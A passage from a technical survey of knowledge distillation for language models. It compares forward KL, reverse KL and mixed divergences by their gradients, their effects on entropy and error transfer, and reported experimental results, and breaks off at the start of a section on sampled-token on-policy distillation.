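The mixture and Jensen-Shannon both lie between the two KLs, but they differ on tokens to which the student gives very low probability. The mixture's gradient is the average of the two KL gradients, so it keeps half of the forward-KL push even when the reverse-KL push is practically zero. Jensen-Shannon's gradient multiplies the whole push by the student's probability, so its push is also practically zero.

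The theorem guarantees a much smaller slowdown for a real vocabulary. With about 152,000 tokens the exponent is roughly −1/13, so lowering q₀ by a factor of a million raises q₀^(−1/13) only about threefold. The exponent is so close to zero because the proof has to cover students that spread the probabilities of the other tokens between those of the likely tokens and that of the token to be learned, which leaves no single large gap to use in the proof. The evidence for a large slowdown in language models is therefore mostly experimental.

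### Mode-seeking or slow learning

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that the usual description of reverse KL as mode-seeking does not apply to language models. They say it assumes a continuous, single-peaked student, whereas a softmax student converges to the teacher under either direction of KL after enough epochs. Few people train for that long, and Wu and colleagues found that in the early epochs forward KL fits the head of the teacher's distribution while reverse KL fits the tail. They proposed a loss that combines the two with adaptive weights.

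Their finding about the tail is consistent with the vanishing gradient, because it concerns tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, whereas the gradient vanishes for tokens to which the student gives low probability. Reverse KL quickly lowers a token's probability when the teacher's is far below the student's, but is slow to raise it when the student's is close to zero. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.05 while the teacher gives it one in a million. The push on that token is −0.05 under forward KL and −0.52 under reverse KL. If the two probabilities are exchanged, the push is +0.05 under forward KL and +0.00001 under reverse KL.

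A student trained with reverse KL may therefore fail to learn some of the teacher's outputs simply because training stopped too soon. This could explain a result in *Exploring and Enhancing the Transfer of Distribution in Knowledge Distillation* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-2 and LLaMA students trained with reverse KL reproduced certain features of the teacher's distribution but missed most of its behaviour. But Wu, Tao and colleagues' argument does not entirely rule out mode-seeking, because a small network cannot match its teacher at every prefix at once.

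In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues found that the student reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. This is a large gap, equivalent to perplexities of about 11 and 15, but it is weak evidence of a difference in the quality of generated answers. Cross-entropy is itself a forward KL plus a constant, so it favours a student trained on nearly the same quantity.

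### New programming interfaces

To test the theory, Strauss and colleagues needed tokens that the student model could not yet have learned. They used the names of 96 public Python programming interfaces (APIs), the functions and classes that a software library offers to programmers. The APIs came from 14 libraries, including SciPy and Keras, and were all first released between October 2024 and April 2025, after the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was released in September 2024.

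A frontier model wrote five short programs for each interface, which made 480 prompts. Each prompt contains a comment describing what the program should do and stops just before the interface's name. Strauss and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the same programs, after which it named the right interface for 94% of them. They then trained the student for 900 steps with each of four losses.

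On 93 of the prompts, the student initially gave the first token of the correct name a probability of at most one in a thousand. On these prompts, forward KL and the equal mixture quickly brought the student to the teacher's success rate. Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon were much slower, even at raising the probability of that first token.

A shortage of samples cannot explain this, because the prompt ends exactly where the name begins, so the student faces the decision in every answer, and all four losses used the full vocabulary. However, the reported results are for prompts used in training, and the test checks only the interface's name, not its arguments. The experiment therefore measures how fast a student learns a particular unlikely token, but not how well it can then use the interface in new programs.

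### Errors that only the teacher makes

Slow learning is an advantage when the unlikely token is a mistake. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning teachers to make an error at a known rate. The task was to score eight items and return the scores as a JSON list, and 20% of the lists in each teacher's fine-tuning data ended after the seventh item. Before distillation, the students made this error at most once in 808 samples.

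Every student then trained on its own outputs for 42 steps, once with each direction of KL. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate on new prompts rose for four of the model pairs.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise under reverse KL | Rise under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | below 0.05 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3, 3B from 8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 |
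| Qwen3.5, 0.8B from 9B | 22.0% | below 0.05 | 19.7 |
| Olmo 3, 7B from 32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 |

A repeated item in the middle of the list and two errors in database queries gave the same contrast. The gradients predict this contrast. If the student ends the list early 0.07% of the time and the teacher does so 20% of the time, one visit to that decision shifts the student's log-odds of ending early by about 0.4 per unit of step size under forward KL, and by about 0.008 under reverse KL.

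Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the role of the student's own probability, because they also intervened on the gradient. The decisions after the seventh item make up 0.6% of all positions, and they carried 5 to 14% of the total gradient under forward KL and about 0.1% under reverse KL. When Li and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL gradient to the forward-KL size at those positions alone, keeping its direction, the error passed to the student in every run, with both the Qwen3 and the Llama pair. Shrinking the forward-KL gradient there to the reverse-KL size roughly halved the transfer with Qwen3 and stopped it with Llama. Mixtures of the two divergences passed on the error even when forward KL made up only 5% of the loss, as one would expect from the theorem on the equal mixture.

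Reverse KL may not keep a student from learning the teacher's error when training runs longer. When training ran for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the error at the teacher's rate and the other five did not acquire it at all. When the exact gradient over the full vocabulary replaced the estimate from sampled tokens, all five runs acquired it. The starting rate also mattered, since Qwen3 students that made the error in 0.11% of their samples before training reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps, whereas those that started at 0.05% or below did not.

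A student can also learn a teacher's error through a related habit it already has. Li and colleagues built a student that often continued the list past the eighth item but never ended it early. Training with reverse KL on a teacher that sometimes ended the list early corrected the overrun, but also taught the student to end early. A teacher without this fault corrected the overrun equally well and passed on no error.

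This happens because all prefixes share the network's parameters, so an update at one prefix changes the predictions at others. For the same reason, the formula for free logits predicts which loss passes on the error but not how fast. Li and colleagues found that on held-out prefixes, the change in the log-odds did not scale with the student's probability of the error there. The learning-time theorem also assumes free logits, so its step counts don't predict how long an actual training run will take. Tests can also miss the inherited error. On Qwen3, it appeared only in sampled outputs, not in tests that always took the student's most likely token.

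Piskorz and colleagues observed something similar with a whole style of writing. They told a teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student later answered in Spanish. The student mostly kept to English when it trained with reverse KL on its own outputs. The other three combinations of KL direction and prefix source transferred the Spanish almost completely. They suggest that the teacher still supports English continuations of an English prefix, so a student trained with reverse KL can settle on those. The factor q would have the same effect, because the student gives Spanish words a very low probability after an English prefix. Spanish words are likely after a Spanish prefix from the teacher, so reverse KL can reinforce them there.

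### Larger teachers on mathematical problems

A student already somewhat skilled at a task depends less on unlikely tokens, because it can often reach a solution by steps to which it already assigns reasonable probability. Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. Before distillation, they solved 13.0% and 23.3% of the 500 test problems, respectively. The table gives the students' accuracy after distillation, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

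| Student and loss | 4B teacher | 8B teacher | 14B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, forward KL | 49.9 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 47.5 |
| 0.6B, reverse KL | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| 1.7B, forward KL | 66.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| 1.7B, reverse KL | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| The teacher itself | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

With the smaller student, reverse KL's lead over forward KL grows from 1.7 points with the smallest teacher to 4.0 with the largest. The lead grows because accuracy falls under forward KL and stays level under reverse KL. The two largest teachers are the most accurate, so poorer teacher quality doesn't explain the decline. For the 1.7B student with the 4B teacher, the 0.6-point difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

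Strauss and colleagues attribute the decline to the tokens that each loss makes more likely. At 1,800 positions in teacher-written answers, they identified the token whose probability had risen most during training. The student had usually assigned that token a high probability before training with reverse KL, but often a low one before training with forward KL, particularly with the 32B teacher. They suggest that forward KL leads a small student to imitate ways of reasoning that it cannot carry out reliably.

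The students' results before training fit this explanation. Given eight attempts per problem, the 0.6B student solved 53.4% of the test problems at least once, and the 1.7B student solved 69.8%. Training with reverse KL raised their average accuracy on a single attempt almost to these levels. Much of the improvement may therefore come from more reliably solving problems they could already solve some of the time.

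### Losses that stop falling

Reverse KL has trouble with larger teachers too, even if its final accuracy holds up better. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, trained students with token-level reverse KL for 200 updates on programming and mathematics. Two of their teachers were copies of the student after further reinforcement learning (RL), and five were larger models. The loss ended 96.2% below its starting value on average with the RL-trained copies, but only 25.1% below it with the larger teachers. Five of the seven runs illustrate the difference:

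| Student | Teacher | Initial loss | Lowest loss | Share of the accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, programming | RL-trained copy | 0.120 | 0.001 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 | 0.081 | 13.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | RL-trained copy | 0.455 | 0.017 | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | Skywork-7B | 0.210 | 0.131 | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 | 0.089 | 15.6% |

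In mathematics, the RL-trained copy started with more than three times the loss of R1-Distill-7B but ended with far less, so initial KL distance does not explain the plateaus.

Zhao and colleagues measured the learning signal as the squared gradient norm divided by twice the remaining loss. With the larger teachers, this signal fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. They also examined the term that the stop-gradient removes, which is the effect of each update on which prefixes the student will reach. In the programming run with the larger teacher, they found no sign that this term cancelled the progress at 19 of 20 checkpoints. The results in mathematics were mixed.

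In theory, reverse KL can produce a weak gradient even when much disagreement remains. RL-trained copies also seem likely to differ from the student mainly in how often they do things it already does, and reverse KL easily corrects such differences. But the experiments do not establish that reverse KL explains the weak gradient, because Zhao and colleagues never trained with forward KL. They do not claim to know why the gradient weakens.

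Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a student on the teacher's answers before distillation did not improve final accuracy, which counts against the factor q being the main obstacle. Fine-tuning raises the probability of unlikely tokens without that factor, so it should have helped if the factor were the main obstacle. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, accuracy was 40.2% with fine-tuning and 42.7% without it. With a Qwen3 pair, the figures were 22.6% and 22.7%. The students may have been unable to get much closer to these teachers, at least at the low learning rate used. In all the runs, successful or not, the parameters moved by less than 0.1% of their overall size.

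### Coverage, forgetting and later training

This helps explain why forward KL gave steadier results in the experiments of Piskorz and colleagues. They fine-tuned a separate teacher for each task so that it had something to teach, which made their students more like those learning new interfaces than those practising familiar mathematics. They also limited the size of each gradient during training, which helps reverse KL because its gradients have no upper bound. Without the limit, accuracy under reverse KL fell considerably, while forward KL remained effective even at higher learning rates.

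The choice between forward and reverse KL affects coverage more than single-attempt accuracy. On an arithmetic task, students trained on their own outputs had similar accuracy on one attempt with either divergence, but given ten attempts, those trained with forward KL solved clearly more problems.

The choice of divergence had little effect on forgetting, which Piskorz and colleagues measured on seven benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks. The average score changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one, with only modest differences between prefix sources. The share of parameters that stayed practically unchanged also depended mainly on the learning rate. It was 85 to 90% at the lower rate and 52 to 60% at the higher one.

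Distillation often precedes reinforcement learning. When Piskorz and colleagues trained the distilled students with reinforcement learning for 300 steps on a harder version of the arithmetic task, the students' ranking changed again. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly at first, but their rewards later collapsed. Those distilled with forward KL on teacher-written answers started near zero, improved steadily and finished among the best.

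## Entropy in distillation: forward KL, reverse KL and mixtures

Reinforcement learning after distillation compares different answers to the same prompt, so it needs a student whose outputs vary. The entropy of the student's next-token distribution q, H(q) = −Σ q ln q, measures this variety at a given prefix. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. Zucchet and Linderman studied how the choice of divergence affects entropy. They proved an exact identity for forward KL but found only tendencies for reverse KL.

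### Forward KL: entropy equals training loss

The proof uses one property of language models. Their last layer is linear, so multiplying its weights by 1 + ε multiplies every logit by 1 + ε, which is like lowering the sampling temperature slightly. At one prefix, the derivative of forward KL with respect to ε, taken at ε = 0, is

g = Σ_v q(v) z_v − Σ_v p(v) z_v

Here g is the average logit under the student minus the average logit under the teacher. At a stationary point, slightly rescaling the last layer does not change the average loss to first order, so g must average to zero over the training prefixes.

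The log-probability ln q(v) equals z_v minus a constant, so g is also the difference between the cross-entropy and the student's entropy:

H(q) = −Σ_v p(v) ln q(v) − g

Averaging over prefixes removes g, and the cross-entropy splits into the target's entropy and the forward KL. Therefore

average H(q) = average H(p) + average KL(p‖q)

A student trained to convergence with forward KL thus has an average entropy at least as high as its teacher's, and the difference equals the remaining divergence. This holds even when the two models are far apart, and for prefixes from any fixed source. The equality holds only on average, so the student may be too certain after some prefixes. It would hold at every prefix if the model could rescale its logits there without affecting other prefixes.

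On human text, the right-hand side is the ordinary training loss. Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion, using about two million tokens per checkpoint. In both families, entropy and loss agreed closely at the end of pretraining, even though pretraining usually stops before convergence. Larger models have lower losses and therefore lower entropy.

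After supervised fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models satisfied the identity on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data. This fits the proof, which covers only the data the model last trained on. Fine-tuning also lowered entropy. This is consistent with its use of forward KL, because the identity compares the model with its target, and fine-tuning data has low entropy.

Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models err mainly by giving probability to text outside the data distribution, rather than by being overconfident. The measurements support this only indirectly, because nobody knows the entropy of human text. The models' excess over it has to be inferred from the identity rather than measured directly.

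### Why reverse KL usually lowers entropy

No similar identity holds for reverse KL. Rescaling the logits shows only that, on average over the student's own samples, its log-probabilities vary no more than the teacher's. To see how reverse KL affects entropy, suppose a student cannot distinguish two prefixes and must use the same next-token distribution after both. The arithmetic mean of the teacher's two distributions minimizes forward KL, while their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, minimizes reverse KL.

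| Teacher's probabilities for A, B and C after each prefix | Teacher's entropy | Forward-KL student | Entropy | Reverse-KL student | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) and (0.5, 0.001, 0.499) | 0.700 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.040 | (0.918, 0.041, 0.041) | 0.341 |
| (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) | 1.081 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.089 | (0.403, 0.298, 0.298) | 1.088 |

In the first row, B and C are each nearly impossible after one of the prefixes, so the geometric mean gives both almost no probability. Only A remains likely, and the student's entropy falls to half the teacher's. In the second row, the teacher gives no option a near-zero probability after either prefix, so the arithmetic and geometric means are almost equal, and reverse KL raises entropy as forward KL does.

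The loss, −Σ q ln p − H(q), shows the same contrast. The first term penalises tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, and the second rewards entropy. As the teacher's distribution gets flatter, the penalty becomes similar for every token and the reward for entropy dominates.

Zucchet and Linderman explored this with a small model in which each prefix is a fixed random vector of 128 numbers. The student multiplies the vector by a trainable matrix and applies a softmax over 64 tokens. The standard setting has 2,048 prefixes, and the teacher spreads its probability over the equivalent of 1 to 16 tokens. The matrix can fit only a limited number of prefixes, so adding more makes the task harder.

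With few prefixes, the student matched the teacher's entropy under either KL. With more, forward KL always raised entropy. Reverse KL lowered it up to a threshold, beyond which entropy jumped above the teacher's. A more diffuse teacher caused the same jump. For a nearly uniform teacher, Zucchet and Linderman prove that forward KL, reverse KL and the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergences all reduce to the same least-squares problem, with

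average H(q) − average H(p) ≈ (1 − h/n) · (ln V − average H(p))

Here h is the length of the vectors, n is the number of prefixes, and V is the vocabulary size. With h = 128 and n = 2,048, the student loses 15/16 of what distinguishes the teacher from a uniform guess.

They also varied the weight λ of the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is near forward KL for small λ and near reverse KL for λ close to 1. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as λ rose, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at a particular λ. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on when training stops.

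### Divergence and prefix source compared

On-policy distillation usually combines student-written prefixes with reverse KL, and either could reduce entropy. To separate their effects, Zucchet and Linderman trained a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on math problems. They tested every combination of KL direction (forward or reverse), prefix source (teacher or student) and teacher size (1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters). They ran each of the twelve combinations once, for 800 steps.

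Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every combination. Student-written prefixes gave higher entropy than teacher-written ones, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of the divergence. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL, and training on the student's own outputs slightly counteracts it. Teacher size hardly mattered, but all three teachers were distilled from the same larger models and had almost the same entropy, so a more varied set might give a different result.

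Differences in entropy can look like differences in skill. When the students sampled at temperature 1, reverse KL slightly improved MATH500 accuracy and forward KL reduced it. At temperature 0.6, all twelve students scored between 43.00% and 46.27%, above the untrained student's 42.87%. A student with higher entropy is more likely to pick a wrong token somewhere in a long solution, and a lower temperature reduces that risk. Zucchet and Linderman did not tune the runs for accuracy, so these scores are not a ranking of the divergences.

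The runs also cannot test the entropy identity, because training at low numerical precision left some parameters unchanged, including those that control the overall scale of the logits.

### Entropy collapse in self-distillation

In self-distillation, the extra information in the teacher's prompt makes the teacher more certain than the student, so the student learns to be more certain too. If the teacher is then updated from the student, its entropy falls further, and this can repeat until the model's outputs have almost no variety.

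Zucchet and Linderman observed this collapse with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Their default loss was the Jensen-Shannon divergence with λ = ½. The teacher's parameters were a moving average of the student's that kept 95% of its old value at each update. Entropy was stable with these settings and fell steadily as λ rose, until it collapsed under reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the current student. The moving average prevented this and behaved much like a frozen teacher. When entropy did not collapse, the settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

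The chemistry runs used one seed each, but similar experiments on school arithmetic with three seeds gave the same pattern. Reverse KL at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ reduced arithmetic accuracy below its level before training, while losses closer to forward KL still raised it at three times that rate. In runs of 500 steps, only pure forward KL left the model with more entropy than it started with. Zucchet and Linderman add that a self-distillation paper by Shenfeld and colleagues reports using reverse KL although its code uses forward KL.

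### Restricting the loss to the top k tokens

Storing and comparing probabilities for a whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory and compute, so many implementations use only the k most likely tokens, ranked by either the student's or the teacher's probabilities. *Renormalisation* ignores the remaining probability, the tail, and rescales both distributions to sum to 1 over the chosen tokens. A *tail bucket* treats all the other tokens as one additional token.

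These choices change the gradient. Under forward KL with renormalisation, the logits of tokens in the tail receive no push at all. With a tail bucket, the push on a token v in the tail is

push(v) = q(v) · (P_tail/Q_tail − 1)

where P_tail and Q_tail are the teacher's and the student's total probability in the tail. The entire tail rises or falls together, whatever the teacher's probability for each token in it.

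In Zucchet and Linderman's small model, when the student chose the tokens, a tail bucket gave higher entropy as k decreased, while renormalisation had almost no effect on entropy early in training. When the teacher chose them, the early pattern was reversed. The formula may explain this. The student usually gives its own top k tokens more probability than the teacher does, so P_tail exceeds Q_tail and the bucket raises the whole tail. The student usually gives the teacher's top k tokens less probability than the teacher does, so the student has excess probability in the tail. A bucket lowers the tail, but renormalisation leaves the excess there. The self-distillation runs, in which the student chose the tokens, agreed with the small model.

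### Mixtures with a fixed formula

Several methods aim for a compromise between forward and reverse KL. They differ from the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, and from one another, in a(r), the function of the density ratio r = p/q that determines the push on each token.

Ko, Kim and colleagues introduced *skewed KL* in DistiLLM (2024), an early attempt to make KL distillation more stable. It mixes some of one distribution into the other before comparing them:

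- skewed forward KL is KL(p‖λp + (1 − λ)q), with a(r) = (1 − λ)r / (1 − λ + λr);
- skewed reverse KL is KL(q‖(1 − λ)p + λq), with a(r) = ln s + λ/s − 1, where s = λ + (1 − λ)r.

Mixing limits extreme pushes. At λ = 0.1, a(r) for skewed forward KL is at most 9, however large r becomes. For skewed reverse KL, a(r) never falls below ln 0.1, or about −2.3, so a token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability can't dominate the update. Limiting forward KL also slows learning, because the push on a very unlikely token again shrinks with q.

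Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ToDi*, choose the mixture separately for each token in the vocabulary. Their loss at one prefix is

Σ_v [ w_v · p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)) + (1 − w_v) · q(v) ln(q(v)/p(v)) ], with w_v = p(v)/(p(v) + q(v))

and a stop-gradient on w_v. Tokens that the student underestimates get mostly forward KL, and tokens that it overestimates get mostly reverse KL. Differentiating gives a(r) = (r² − 1 + ln r)/(1 + r). The table shows a(r) for each loss, shifted so that it is zero when the student matches the teacher.

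| Loss | r = 0.001 | r = 0.1 | r = 10 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1.00 | −0.90 | 9.00 | 999 |
| Reverse KL | −6.91 | −2.30 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| Equal mixture of the two KLs | −3.95 | −1.60 | 5.65 | 503 |
| Jensen-Shannon, λ = ½ | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.85 | 3.11 |
| Skewed forward KL, λ = 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.80 | 3.84 | 8.02 |
| Skewed reverse KL, λ = 0.1 | −1.40 | −1.23 | 2.12 | 6.70 |
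| ToDi | −7.90 | −2.99 | 9.21 | 999 |

ToDi's a(r) always increases with r, so its gradient is that of an ordinary f-divergence, and a student with enough capacity still converges to the teacher. This a(r) also closely resembles that of the equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, which already follows reverse KL when r is small and forward KL when r is large. The mixture's values are between about half and two thirds of ToDi's. Adam is largely insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, so the two should train similarly.

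Jung and colleagues nevertheless found that ToDi beat the equal mixture on all five of their benchmarks with a GPT-2 student, and beat every fixed ratio they tried with a TinyLLaMA student. Reversing the weights, so that overestimated tokens got mostly forward KL, did worse than the equal mixture. The reversed weights give a(r) = r ln r/(1 + r), which returns to zero as r approaches zero, so a token that the teacher almost never uses gets practically the same bracket as one the student already matches.

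### Diversity-aware reverse KL

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, trace the overconfidence of reverse KL to one term in its gradient. Let m be the token in the training text, and let p̂ and q̂ be the teacher's and student's distributions over all other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Reverse KL then splits into

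KL(q‖p) = KL( (q_m, 1 − q_m) ‖ (p_m, 1 − p_m) ) + (1 − q_m) · KL(q̂‖p̂)

The first term compares only the probability of m. The second compares the other tokens, but raising q_m also reduces it by shrinking the factor 1 − q_m. This adds an upward push of q_m(1 − q_m)·KL(q̂‖p̂) to the logit of m, even when q_m is already correct.

For example, suppose the teacher's probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the student's are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), with m the first token. Under reverse KL, one gradient step of size 1 raises m's logit by 0.13 and its probability from 0.6 to about 0.67. Forward KL does not change that logit. The reverse KL gradient on m's logit disappears once the student matches the teacher on the other tokens, but a small student may never do so.

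Diversity-aware reverse KL (DRKL) replaces the factor 1 − q_m with a constant γ. This removes the extra push on m and strengthens the pushes that align the other tokens with one another. If the student assigns m a probability of 0.95, these pushes are 20γ times as large as under reverse KL. Luong and colleagues used γ = 0.5 or 1.

They tested it on fixed, teacher-generated answers to instructions. The table shows average Rouge-L scores from their experiments and from those of Jung and colleagues, who used the same five benchmarks.

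| Loss | GPT-2 120M, ToDi tests | TinyLLaMA 1.1B, ToDi tests | GPT-2 120M, DRKL tests | OPT 1.3B, DRKL tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 18.12 | 24.00 | 16.66 | 20.91 |
| Reverse KL | 18.38 | 24.09 | 19.34 | 21.07 |
| Equal mixture | – | – | 18.66 | 21.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 17.20 | 23.03 | 18.61 | 21.36 |
| Skewed forward KL | 17.42 | 24.01 | 19.37 | 20.91 |
| Skewed reverse KL | 18.00 | 23.93 | 19.48 | 20.61 |
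| ToDi | 18.66 | 24.83 | – | – |
| DRKL | – | – | 20.83 | 23.11 |

Each new method has the highest average in its own tests, and GPT-4 also rated ToDi's answers above those of the other losses. But the gains are similar in size to the differences between the two set-ups. With a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 teacher and the same size of student, skewed forward KL scored 17.42 in one paper, below plain forward KL, and 19.37 in the other, well above it. With this student, ToDi beats reverse KL by 0.28 points and DRKL beats it by 1.49.

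Luong and colleagues trained each student with the same settings for every loss, so they did not compare DRKL with a plain KL tuned on its own. They sampled answers at temperature 1. The forward-KL student was less confident than the reverse-KL student (0.75 against 0.91), so a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap between them. DRKL increased diversity only modestly over reverse KL. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.755 under forward KL, 0.601 under reverse KL and 0.622 under DRKL, so DRKL recovered about a seventh of the difference between forward and reverse KL.

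Luong and colleagues argue that simple mixtures fail because reverse-KL gradients have no upper bound and overwhelm those of forward KL. In their small test, the reverse-KL gradient was up to eight times as large as the forward-KL gradient early in training. Their argument holds for tokens whose probability the student overestimates, but forward KL dominates the mixture for tokens whose probability it greatly underestimates.

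### Choosing by the teacher's uncertainty

A mixture can also vary from one prefix to the next. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain. The paper reports that after on-policy distillation from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, 6.8% of the student's tokens came from distributions with an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5% for the teacher. An entropy of 1 corresponds to about 2.7 equally likely tokens. These distributions are far from the nearly uniform ones for which reverse KL raises entropy, so the two findings are compatible.

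The loss at each student-written prefix is

reverse KL + 1[H(p) > 0.8] · KL(p̃‖q)

Here p̃ is the teacher's distribution restricted to its 16 most likely tokens and rescaled. The method estimates the reverse KL from the sampled token, with a limit on large updates, but computes the forward KL over all 16 tokens. The forward KL term is active at 15 to 20% of positions, where it adds p̃(v) − q(v) to the negative gradient at each logit. This lowers the logit of every token outside the teacher's top 16, because p̃ is zero there while q, which is not rescaled, is still positive.

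Jin and colleagues motivate the method with a test on 80 tokens in which a student samples only from its ten most likely tokens. Under reverse KL, the student's most likely token changed 7 times with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one. Part of this instability comes from the test's update, which adds the raw reward to the sampled token's logit without subtracting the average reward. An uncertain teacher has much of its probability outside any ten tokens, so the average reward stays negative and keeps pushing the sampled tokens out of the top ten.

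The evidence from language models is stronger. On six mathematical benchmarks, the method beat standard on-policy distillation for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points. The next table gives averages over four of the benchmarks for the 1.7-billion-parameter student.

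| Loss on student-written prefixes | Average accuracy | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Forward KL | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| Reverse KL plus an entropy bonus | 30.2 | 49.4 |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL at every position | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL at a random 20% of positions | 29.4 | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 31.7 | 50.7 |

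The student trained with forward KL added everywhere solved as many problems within eight attempts as the one trained with it added selectively, so the selection mainly improved average accuracy. The entropy bonus kept the student's entropy at a similar level but left the student further from the teacher where the teacher was uncertain, so high entropy alone does not ensure that the student assigns probability to the same alternatives as the teacher.

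Two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Jin and colleagues tuned the forward-KL baseline by varying the share of student-written text, and fully student-written text worked best. Jung and colleagues varied the ratio of the two KLs. Neither comparison shows how the new method performs against a plain KL with its own best learning rate and sampling temperature, the two settings that most affected Zucchet and Linderman's results.

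## On-policy distillation in practice: gradients from sampled tokens

Most of the distillation losses above need the teacher's probabilities for many tokens at every prefix. Many developers use only the teacher's probability for the token that the student sampled. For reverse KL this gives the right gradient on average, but small changes to the method can produce the gradient of a different divergence, or one that doesn't correspond to any divergence.

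### The log-ratio recipe

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version. The student samples an answer, and the teacher scores it in a single pass. The reward for each token is ln r = ln p − ln q, which the policy-gradient step treats as a constant. Each token's update excludes the rewards of later tokens, so the future agreement bias of sequence-level reverse KL does not arise. Thinking Machines Lab found no improvement from including later rewards. Reinforcement learning software often already has a KL penalty towards a reference model, so the only change needed can be to replace the reference model with the teacher.

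The method is popular because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the Qwen3 technical report, where a student that solved 55.0% of the AIME 2024 competition problems reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. In the lab's own replication, an 8-billion-parameter student first trained on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model, then went from 60% to about 70% in roughly 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The lab recommends such initial training because reverse KL mostly redistributes probability among outputs the student can already produce. This is consistent with the student learning unlikely tokens slowly under that loss.

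Several developers use the recipe to merge specialised models into one. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, sends each prompt to the specialist for its domain and uses only that teacher's log-probability for each sampled token. It drops task rewards and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, whereas *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps a penalty for moving away from the initial student. Research notes on *Kimi K3*, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, describe merging nine specialists by on-policy distillation. According to *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K3's developers clip the log-ratio for stability. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also clips it when training robot planners, because a few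 tokens have extreme log-ratios.

The teacher computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, but the sampled-token loss avoids storing, sending and comparing all of them. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an answer of 8,192 tokens has about 1.2 billion teacher log-probabilities, and the sampled-token loss uses 8,192 of them. LMSYS (2026) gives this reason for adding sparse teacher scoring to Miles, a training framework. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) also says that the full-vocabulary loss requires a lot of computation. *OPD+* cites DeepSeek-V4 in connection with the extra infrastructure that a loss on many logits requires. *P²-MOPD* (2026) sums the loss over a set of candidate tokens at each prefix, rather than using one token or the whole vocabulary.

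### What a frozen reward leaves out

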